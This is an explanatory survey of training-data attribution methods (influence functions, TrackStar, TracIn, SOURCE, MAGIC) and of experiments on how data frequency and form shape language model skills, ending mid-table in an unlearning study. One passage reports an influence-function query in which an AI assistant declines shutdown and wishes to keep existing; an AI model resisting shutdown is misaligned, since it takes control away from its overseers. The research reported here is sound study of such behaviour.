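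The random matrix that reduces a 300-million-parameter model's gradient to 1,024 numbers would fill more than a terabyte, so Park and colleagues' software generates its entries as needed and never stores them.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, adapted this approach to a full pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, computes

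$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and scores a training passage by the cosine of the angle between its $G$ and the query's. $V$ is the optimiser's running estimate of each parameter's squared gradient, so dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating. $P$ is the random projection, down to 65,536 numbers. $R$ stands in for the curvature, and Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the test queries, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of a template.

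TrackStar uses the cosine, which ignores the size of the gradient. Otherwise, long and irrelevant passages would score highly because their gradients are large. But a cosine has no units, so TrackStar scores can rank passages but don't measure how much each one changes accuracy or loss.

### Following the training run

EK-FAC and TrackStar use the finished model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which instead adds up the changes in test loss from each time the model trained on an example. One step with learning rate $\eta$ on the example $z_m$ alone changes the test loss by about $-\eta\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) \cdot \nabla L(z_m)$, the same alignment term that appeared in the comparison of learning rates.

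In the one-parameter case, a gradient step on the training example 6 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter from 3 to 3.3. The formula predicts that the test loss rises by 0.3, and it actually rises by 0.345.

Tracking every step is impractical, so the usual version of TracIn adds the dot products of gradients at a handful of checkpoints, each multiplied by the learning rate at that checkpoint. This doesn't require a Hessian. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the step-by-step version almost certainly gives two identical documents different scores because the model trains on them at different times, while the checkpoint version always gives them the same score. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that many researchers use only the last checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to a single dot product.

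TracIn credits an example with its immediate effect on the loss, but later training may undo that effect. Unrolling methods follow the effect to the end of the run. In plain gradient descent, each step after a small shift in the parameters multiplies that shift by $I - \eta H$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step keeps 90% of the shift, so about 12% remains after 20 steps. With a curvature of 0.1, about 82% remains. Data from late in training tends to have more influence partly because fewer steps remain to shrink its effect.

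Exact unrolling requires the state of the model at every step. When Bae and colleagues wrote, the largest model they knew of that anyone had fully unrolled had 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. If a segment has $K$ steps, the inverse curvature in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ becomes

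$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

In steep directions this is close to $1/\sigma$, as in the ordinary influence function. In flat directions it is close to $\eta K$, because the parameters could move only a limited distance during training. With $\eta K = 10$ and a curvature of 0.001, the result is about 10 instead of 1,000, almost the same as with a damping of 0.1. In SOURCE, the damping effect therefore comes from the limited amount of training, whereas EK-FAC users have to choose the damping by hand. SOURCE can also treat stages of training separately, so a researcher can estimate what a pretraining document contributed to a model after fine-tuning. Bae and colleagues tested it on models of up to 120 million parameters.

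*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations. It computes the exact derivative of the final measurement with respect to the weight of every training example, working backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step it records how much each example in that batch contributed. It rebuilds each intermediate model by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't need to store them all. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced this procedure and applied it to models of up to 2 billion parameters.

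The result applies to one specific run, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that this is the right approach for studying a particular model, and that averaging over several runs answers the more usual question about the training procedure. The derivative still gives only a linear approximation, so MAGIC predicts the effect of removing 1% of the data better than the effect of removing 20%.

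All of these methods return a score for each training example with respect to one measurement, but their requirements differ a great deal.

| Method | Needs | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence | Finished model, candidate text | One fit per model, then a gradient for every candidate in each batch of queries | Behaviour near the final parameters is enough; layers are independent |
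| TRAK | One or more trained models or checkpoints | One gradient per example for each model; storage for the compressed gradients | The model is nearly linear around its final parameters |
| TrackStar | Finished model, optimiser's record of gradient sizes | One gradient per passage; 87 terabytes of storage for 365 million passages | The direction of a gradient matters and its length doesn't |
| TracIn | Checkpoints and learning rates | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | A few checkpoints can represent all the steps |
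| SOURCE | Checkpoints and learning rates | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints (six in the experiments) | Gradients and curvature are steady within a segment |
| MAGIC | The whole training procedure, including the order of the data | Three to five times the cost of training, for each measurement | Training is repeatable, and small changes in the data have smooth effects |

MAGIC is the fastest method for a single question about a small model. On CIFAR-10 it took 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. For a thousand questions MAGIC is slower than both, because it repeats its computation for each one. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to avoid this repetition by recovering the derivatives for many questions together. Standard training is also often not smooth enough for MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy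 is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't score the data used in those steps.

### Larger models and more abstract influences

Before 2023, researchers had run influence functions on models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most queries, they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens and listed those that would most raise the probability of a given completion.

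In one query, an AI assistant declines to be shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. The most influential passages for the smallest model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" but were about subjects like the appointment of bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

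Mathematics and code followed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the small model's top passages included a legal text about the clips that hold up a lift, while the large model's included worked solutions to other problems. For a fragment of a search algorithm with meaningless variable names, one of the large model's top passages was the same algorithm in another programming language.

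These comparisons depend on people reading the lists and choosing examples. Grosse and colleagues also set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant and the researchers did not know whether the influence was real or an error. In a test that needed less judgement, they took the ten most influential English passages for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and measured the passages' influence on the translated queries. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model and increased with model size.

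They also looked for signs that the models were copying. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that if a model spliced together pieces of its training text, the influential passages should contain nearly identical thoughts. The scores were evidence against this. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries the researchers plotted had a passage above 1. Influence was still uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

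One result suggests that the models generalize poorly when the order of related phrases is reversed. The researchers wrote training sentences about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and measured their influence on a query that contained the office and had the name as its completion. Sentences with the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the office made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model stores facts about words it has already processed in its lower layers and facts about words it must predict in its upper layers. They warn that a model might still learn to connect the two through changes in training that influence functions can't detect.

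The models are old now and were much smaller than the largest of their time. The scores also cover only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, and not the attention heads. Still, the trend with size matters for mapping capabilities, because searching a corpus for text that resembles a skill's test questions may find the right data for a small model but miss much of it for a large one.

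### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

A document can support an answer without having caused it. Chang and colleagues measured how often the documents in a real corpus that support an answer differ from those that cause it. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then searched all of C4 for the ten passages most relevant to each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located.

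The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that counts matching words, and Gecko, which compares the meanings of texts. Neither BM25 nor Gecko uses the model under study. To check whether the retrieved passages stated the fact, the researchers used the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top passage states it, ½ if the second passage is the first to do so, and so on. They also trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

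| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

BM25 was about twice as good at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability about two and a half times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences already labelled as stating the fact, so the gap is not only due to BM25 finding bad statements.

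Many of the influential passages contained clues that the model could use to guess the answer. The top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was about another man named Alemayehu, and the model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from the name. The top passage for a man's native language gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other influential passages were noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for the city where Cadillac began.

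The extra training step shows how a passage would affect the finished model, not how it affected the model during pretraining. For the most common facts, fewer of the influential passages stated the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned these facts too well for another statement to add much. Overall, though, as the models grew and trained for longer, more of the passages TrackStar chose stated the facts.

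Researchers can also use the method to examine wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and for 28.5% of these TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset's answer was "comedian".

### From one prediction to a capability

A capability covers many inputs, so an entry in a map from data to capabilities needs a measurement over many questions. The simplest choice is the average loss on a benchmark with $n$ questions:

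$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} f_q(\theta), \qquad \nabla F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \nabla f_q$$

Because the influence formula is linear in this gradient, a document's influence on the average is the average of its influences on the questions. A researcher can therefore average the benchmark's gradients first and score the corpus once. With MAGIC, a thousand questions then require one measurement instead of a thousand. *GUILD* (2026), which selects demonstrations for imitation learning, uses MAGIC this way, with an evaluation metric for the whole target task as its measurement. The rows of the map can be averages too. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* notes that TracIn extends easily to whole datasets.

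A document's average influence on a benchmark can hide the harm it does on some of the questions. Suppose one document raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 1 unit on each of four arithmetic questions, and another raises it by 5 on the two about addition and lowers it by 3 on the two about division. Both average 1, so a single score for "arithmetic" would hide the second document's negative effect on division.

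Questions with large gradients can also dominate the average. If one question's gradient is (10, 0) and another's is (0, 1), their average is (5, 0.5), which points almost entirely in the direction of the first gradient. Scaling both gradients to length 1 before averaging gives them equal weight, but the result is no longer the gradient of the average loss.

The format of a benchmark causes a subtler problem. Details specific to single questions tend to cancel in the average, but anything the questions share remains, including the layout of a multiple-choice test. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem with single facts, where many top passages merely resembled the template of the query, so TrackStar reduces the weight of shared components. This correction is riskier for a capability. A thousand addition problems share both a layout and the need for addition, so a correction that removes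 the influence of the layout may also weaken that of addition.

Finally, gradients require a measurement that changes smoothly with the parameters. Accuracy stays constant under small parameter changes and then jumps when an answer flips, so researchers use loss or log-probability instead. These measures give a good score to a document that makes the model more confident in answers it already gets right, even if the document doesn't help the model answer any more questions correctly.

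## How the frequency and form of examples decide what is learned

Influence scores rank individual documents, but a developer deciding what to collect needs to know which properties make a document useful. Researchers can control two such properties in experiments: how often a fact or task appears in training, and what form it takes each time.

### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in two sets of factual questions. They called a document relevant if it named both the subject of the question and the answer, so any page that mentions Dante and Florence counts towards "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those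 with around 10,000.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which meant deleting about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model couldn't answer those either. Removing a document that clearly states a fact can therefore have no effect if the model never learned the fact from it.

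The counts were rough. Of 300 "relevant" documents the researchers read, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

These models are now old, and the explanation for the pattern may no longer be that models have no room for rare facts, as researchers used to assume. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models encode the least popular fifth of facts almost as often as the most popular fifth, but have more trouble recalling the rare ones. A wrong answer from such a model is therefore weaker evidence that the training data failed to teach the fact.

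### Why small models lose rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied why larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones don't. They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

More data shrinks only the last term. A small model can't get below $L_0 + A/N^{\alpha}$ no matter how long it trains, but a large enough model can get below that level with a finite amount of data. The formula may not hold for unlimited data, so Huang and colleagues use it only as motivation.

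To find out what the small model misses, they analysed a simplified network that has room for a limited number of features and must share them among several tasks. The usefulness of feature $j$ of task $k$ is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the task's share of the data and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature matters to the task. The network with the lowest total loss keeps the features with the highest $u$.

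Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplied by frequency, the importance of the common task's first five features is 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and that of the rare task's best feature is 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only features of the common task. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature, rather than the common task's fifth.

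The same competition happens during training. When the four-feature network trains on some rare examples, its weights move towards the rare feature and away from the common task's fourth one. That raises the loss on 95% of the data, so the following batches push the weights back. By the time more rare examples arrive, the network has to start again. Huang and colleagues show that the size of the common tasks' gradient is at most

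$$2\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\,\delta}$$

where $\delta$ measures how much of the common tasks the network has yet to learn and $\lambda_{\max}$ is fixed by the data. A larger network can make $\delta$ small. The common tasks then barely move the weights, and what the network learned from one batch of rare examples survives until the next.

They tested this account by training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma. They inserted examples of two tasks that the text was unlikely to contain already. Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, which were given hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, "pony" stands for true, so "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, starting again from 0 after 99. The models trained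 on half of each task's 10,000 possible examples and were tested on the rest, so memorising examples was not enough.

The frequency of examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and could also solve unseen examples. On addition, only the larger models that saw frequent examples solved unseen ones. The spacing of examples also mattered. Models that received 100 examples every 100 batches ended with a higher loss on the comparison task than models that received one in every batch, although both received the same total.

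Huang and colleagues also looked for the interference directly, in the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task. They measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model, where ordinary text kept moving these neurons along the task's direction by chance. In the billion-parameter model, it was almost exactly zero (± 0.02).

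This is good evidence for one mechanism by which size helps, but not a full explanation. Larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example, and the experiments did not include models above 4 billion parameters or unusually long training. In practice, adding more examples of a rare task may still take less compute than training a bigger model.

### Thresholds

Models can go from learning almost nothing to learning most of a dataset over a narrow range of frequencies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people, then tested whether the models could complete sentences about those people. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when 320,000 biographies made up 10 to 25% of the training data, and improved steadily only above 30%.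 With a larger set of biographies, models with 410 million parameters had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share and 80% accuracy at 40%.

Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the biographies even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, explain this by competition for capacity. A model with limited capacity minimizes its total loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity, and below the threshold that is always more web text.

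Their theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model of size $M$ learns a fact is proportional to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$, where $\alpha$ describes how fast the loss on web text falls as model size grows. The predicted exponent was 1.28, and they measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Huang and colleagues' models learned from a share far smaller than 25%, but they had to learn only a single rule that covers all the examples. Each biography contains new, unrelated facts, and with 320,000 biographies sharing that 25%, each one made up less than a millionth of the training data. The rarity of each biography also explains why discarding some of them helped. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when the mixture contained all of them. When the researchers kept only half, without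 changing the biographies' total share, each remaining one appeared twice as often and the model answered 37% of the questions about the full set.

### The same facts in different words

A model that has memorised a text perfectly may still be unable to use the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birth date, university and employer, in six sentences, always in the same order. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

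With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy, but they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. A larger model did no better after 1,350 passes over the data. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which came directly after the name in every biography.

When the training data instead contained five biographies of each person, with different wording and the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Changing only the wording gave 41%. Five shuffled copies of the same six sentences gave 70%, so changing only the order helped a great deal.

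Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by where the model stores each fact. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's activations at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, not to the person's name, and a question supplies only the name. With five shuffled versions of each biography, the sentences before the employer varied, and the classifier predicted the employer almost perfectly right after the name.

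Mixing questions into pretraining can also help, even without varied biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in the pretraining data, models answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that models can generalise from facts they learned by rote, after training on a small subset of them with meaningful prompts. But the models memorised those facts with a single artificial token, reused across facts, in place of a normal prompt. This format is simpler than a biography with the fact in its fifth sentence, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's findings.

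### Data that favours learning from context

The arrangement of examples can also determine whether a model stores information in its weights or reads it from its input. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using small transformers trained on images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character for the model to label. A character's label stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorise it.

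In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label. The model could either recall that label from training or copy it from earlier in the sequence. The researchers tested these two abilities separately. In one test, they showed the model characters it had never seen, with randomly assigned labels, so it had to use the context. In the other, the context contained no useful label, so the model had to rely on memory.

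Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation of labels. Increasing the number of character types from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effects. In-context learning required both burstiness and rarity. Burstiness gives the model something to copy, and rarity slows memorisation of each label. In-context learning also increased when a character had different labels in different sequences, and when the drawings of it were more varied.

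Real language models can both memorise and learn from context, and Chan and colleagues found one kind of data that produced both abilities. They made the frequency of each character type proportional to $1/x$, where $x$ is its frequency rank. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern. With 12,800 types, the ten most common account for about 29% of appearances, and each of the others is fairly rare. The model memorised the common types and used context for new ones. When all types were equally frequent, it relied on context alone, and when the distribution was much steeper, it lost most of its in-context learning.

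Recurrent networks, an older design, never learned from context on the same kind of data, so the data alone isn't enough. The experiment used labeled images, which differ from ordinary text in many ways, although *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies a similar effect of repeated word pairs.

Uneven frequencies can also produce shortcuts in language models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained models to compare countries by area or GDP. With the usual uneven frequencies, the models went through an early phase of answering based on how often the countries appeared in the data. This phase nearly disappeared when all countries appeared equally often in both the ordinary text and the task examples.

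### From controlled tasks to natural skills

Each entry in a map from data to capabilities therefore needs to include the model's size and the frequency and format of the examples. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, models above a certain size learned more than 60% of the biographies in a mixture, while smaller models trained on the same mixture learned almost none. A developer who used one of the smaller models as a proxy for a larger one would conclude that the biographies were useless. Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies would score nearly perfectly if the map were based on sentence completion, but near zero if it were based on question answering.

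The frequency a natural skill needs is harder to determine because nobody has an exact count of its examples. Addition can appear in a textbook, an invoice or a story, which is why Huang and colleagues chose inserted tasks. They also estimated the frequency of two natural tasks by counting fixed phrases, such as "it has increased from" followed by a number. Their models learned these tasks and the inserted comparison task in order of frequency. But the counts are lower bounds, since they miss every other wording.

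Gu and colleagues also tested a more natural skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with standard worked examples, and again found thresholds in both model size and the examples' share of the training data. However, they had to remove the natural text to control the number of examples. For real facts, they used visits to Wikipedia pages as a proxy for frequency in the training data. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, as the theory predicts, but the rate of improvement differed between families.

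A more basic difficulty is that models can learn natural skills partly from related data. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned to judge replies to check from games that contained no checks, so a count of relevant examples would have been zero. Huang and colleagues' random tokens prevent this, because nothing else in the corpus depends on their hidden values. A threshold measured with inserted tasks may therefore be too high for a skill that much of the corpus supports indirectly, and too low for one like writing proofs, which requires many more features than comparing two hidden numbers.

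Changing how often natural examples appear in full-sized training runs would give better evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers rarely do this because of the cost. The existing experiments show the direction of these effects more reliably than they show how many examples a particular skill needs.

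## Which parts of a corpus support which skills

Researchers control the data when they insert tasks into it, but models learn most of their skills from text that nobody arranged for that purpose. Several groups have therefore started with a trained model, chosen questions it can answer, and searched its training data for text that supports the answers. The first of these studies compared factual questions with reasoning questions. A later one divided a corpus into hundreds of labelled regions and roughly mapped which regions support which skills.

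### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) applied EK-FAC influence functions to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It scored about 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) for their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

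Their main measure was how similarly the same documents influenced different questions. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For two slope problems with different numbers, a document that helped with one often helped with the other. We would expect this if the document taught a method, since a page that only contained the answer to one problem would not help with the other. The researchers also searched the most influential documents for the answers. They often found the answers to factual questions, but usually not the answers to the mathematical problems or the results of intermediate steps. Many of the influential documents for those problems demonstrated a procedure, using formulas or code.

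The contrast is a matter of degree, because Chang and colleagues found that many of the passages with the most influence on a fact don't state it. Ruis and colleagues also used only mathematical reasoning problems. Mathematical procedures are easy to recognise in a document, but it is much less obvious what kind of document would teach someone to interpret a friend's silence.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast without using gradients. In *Generalization vs. Memorization*, they counted how often related phrases from a task's inputs and outputs, such as an English phrase and its French equivalent, occur together in the Pile. They then measured how closely the output probabilities of Pythia models followed these counts. The relationship was strongest for factual questions, and it strengthened with model size only for those questions. On translation and reasoning,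 larger models performed better and produced more novel output.

Counting phrases takes so little compute that it can be done over a whole corpus, but it can't separate text the model learned something from and text that is common wherever a subject is well covered. Still, two quite different methods give the same broad pattern, which Matlin and colleagues describe as memorisation-like support for knowledge and generalisation-like support for reasoning. Neither method shows which kinds of page support a given skill.

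### Dividing a corpus into regions

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to answer that question. It investigates where social reasoning comes from in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The model's training mixture, drawn from Dolma 3, repeats many documents, so the team first removed the duplicates, reducing 3.87 billion entries to 1.26 billion documents.

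They sorted these with WebOrganizer, a labelling system by Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025). It gives each web page one of 24 topics, such as health, literature or social life, and one of 24 formats, such as academic writing, news article or Q&A forum. Wettig and colleagues built it by reviewing existing web directories, having a large language model label sample pages, and revising the definitions by hand. A small trained classifier then labels pages at scale. Each pairing of a topic with a format is a region, giving 576 in total, so a medical paper and a forum thread about back pain share a topic but fall into different regions.

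The regions range in size from 436 documents, for documentation about social life, to 44 million, for academic writing about science and technology, which has 14% of the tokens. A proportional sample would have contained very few documents from many regions, so Matlin and colleagues took 10,000 from each region, or all of its documents if it had fewer. The resulting sample has 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

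With equal sampling, the map estimates the effect of a typical document from a region rather than the effect of the whole region. The study's strongest result shows that the two can differ by a factor of hundreds.

### From document scores to a map

Matlin and colleagues scored every sampled document with TrackStar, which compares the directions of compressed gradients. For a document $x$ and a question $q$, the score is

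$$s(x,q) = \sum_k \tilde g_k^{\text{base}}(x) \cdot \tilde g_k^{\text{inst}}(q)$$

Here $k$ runs over the model's weight matrices, and each $\tilde g_k$ is a gradient compressed to 256 numbers, adjusted for curvature and scaled to length 1. The document's gradient comes from the base model, which has only been pretrained, and the question's gradient comes from the Instruct model, which was trained further to follow instructions.

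Single-document scores are too noisy to interpret. One tutorial in the adult-content category, for example, scored as strongly supportive on six different tests of social, moral and language skills. Matlin and colleagues therefore averaged the scores within each region. For a region $r$ with sampled documents $D_r$ and a benchmark with $n$ questions,

$$I_r = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} s(x,q), \qquad z_r = \frac{I_r - \text{mean}(I)}{\text{sd}(I)}$$

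The mean and standard deviation are taken over the 576 regions. If the regions average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a region with an average of 0.005 gets a $z$ of 2. In practice, the researchers averaged each benchmark's question gradients before scoring.

Averaging scores over 10,000 documents makes independent errors about 100 times smaller, but it doesn't reduce errors that the documents share, such as a bias towards a certain page layout.

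A negative $z$ means that a region scored below the average region, because the formula subtracts the mean. The unstandardised scores are centred near zero, so a negative $z$ usually also means that the region's gradients point against those of the benchmark. Matlin and colleagues call such regions suppressive, but warn that their data isn't necessarily harmful.

### Four benchmarks

The four multiple-choice benchmarks cover two subjects, with two kinds of test for each. SocialIQA has questions about everyday situations, such as what someone will probably want to do after spilling food. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The other two benchmarks are the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. This table gives the average $z$ across all topics for the highest-scoring formats and the lowest-scoring one.

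| Benchmark | Intended to test | Highest formats | Lowest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | Customer support +1.07, documentation +0.44, FAQ +0.35 | News article −0.62 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | Documentation +2.40, academic writing +1.10, legal notices +1.08 | News article −1.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | STEM reasoning | Documentation +1.97, academic writing +0.66, truncated pages +0.56 | Comment section −0.68 |
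| MMLU STEM | STEM knowledge | Documentation +2.29, legal notices +1.24, academic writing +0.57 | News article −0.75 |

Three of the four benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, MMLU STEM and MMLU Social Sciences, have much the same profile. The exception is SocialIQA, which asks questions about people. Knowledge of social sciences such as economics and sociology looked far more like STEM knowledge than like the skill SocialIQA tests. Across the 576 regions, scores for SocialIQA had a correlation of only 0.06 with those for MMLU Social Sciences, compared with 0.09 for MMLU STEM and 0.22 for ARC-Challenge.

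The other three benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another than with SocialIQA, but the size of the gap is unclear because the paper gives the lowest correlation among the three as 0.76 in one place and 0.53 in another. It also reports that the average correlation among the three is 0.52 higher than their average correlation with SocialIQA, which fits only the lower figure.

Among topics, literature and social life scored positively for SocialIQA and negatively for the other benchmarks. Matlin and colleagues compared the social and STEM benchmarks topic by topic. The largest gap was 0.91 for the reasoning pair, in literature, and 0.63 for the knowledge pair, in software development. They concluded that reasoning draws on more specialised text than knowledge does.

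### One small region

Much of this depends on one region, literature in the customer-support format. Its $z$ is +16.0 for SocialIQA, −7.3 for MMLU Social Sciences, −5.8 for MMLU STEM and −1.9 for ARC-Challenge. The pages average 245 words and are mostly short questions and answers from book clubs, so the label is misleading.

Each region's score counts for one twenty-fourth of its topic's average, so the published figures are enough to calculate this region's effect. It contributes (16.0 + 1.9)/24, or about 0.75, to the gap of 0.91 for literature. Without this region, the literature gap would be about 0.17, and the largest gap for the reasoning pair would be 0.67, for travel, barely above the 0.63 for the knowledge pair. The evidence that reasoning is more specialised than knowledge is therefore weak. The customer-support format would also fall from +1.07 to +0.42 for SocialIQA, just below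 documentation.

The finding that SocialIQA differs from the other benchmarks holds up better. The region accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's scores, since 16² is 256 and the squares of all 576 scores sum to 576. Leaving that region out raises SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to between about 0.34 and 0.37, still well below 0.53.

The region is also tiny, with about 34,000 documents in the whole corpus, compared with 10.7 million for creative writing about literature. If a typical page of that creative writing had one three-hundredth of the influence of a typical book-club page, the two regions would contribute about equally. A developer who removed all the book-club pages might see no change in the model, even though those pages rank highest on the map.

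Among the 20 highest-scoring regions for SocialIQA, ten contain dialogue or personal writing, and the other ten contain documentation, structured data and similar formal text. The second and third highest are industrial documentation and health documentation. Ai2's account of the study describes SocialIQA as relying on narrative, interpersonal writing, which fits only half of these regions. Ai2 also reports that dialogue-rich text had more influence on both reasoning benchmarks than on the knowledge benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, the book-club region scored −0.8 on questions the model got right and −6.8 on those it got wrong. Because both scores are negative, the difference between them is not evidence that book-club text helps with science.

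### Testing the scores by unlearning

Attribution scores are estimates, so Matlin and colleagues tested them by unlearning, which trains a finished model further to remove the effect of chosen documents. It is an imperfect substitute for retraining without them. They took the base model and trained a small set of added weights to make it worse at predicting the chosen documents, then measured the loss in accuracy:

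$$\gamma = A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}$$

For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents from the same topic. The difference in damage is $d = \gamma_{\text{influence}} - \gamma_{\text{random}}$. If unlearning any text about literature would do as much damage as unlearning the most influential documents on it, $d$ should be close to zero for that topic. The 24 topics and three random seeds gave 72 pairs for each benchmark.

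HCAI-Lab's own results page, *Capabilibara* (2026), reports that each influential set had 200 documents and each random set had 1,000. Targeted unlearning therefore had to do more damage than random unlearning with a fifth as many documents. These are the median differences, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Extra damage from unlearning influential documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | +1.3 to +2.2 |
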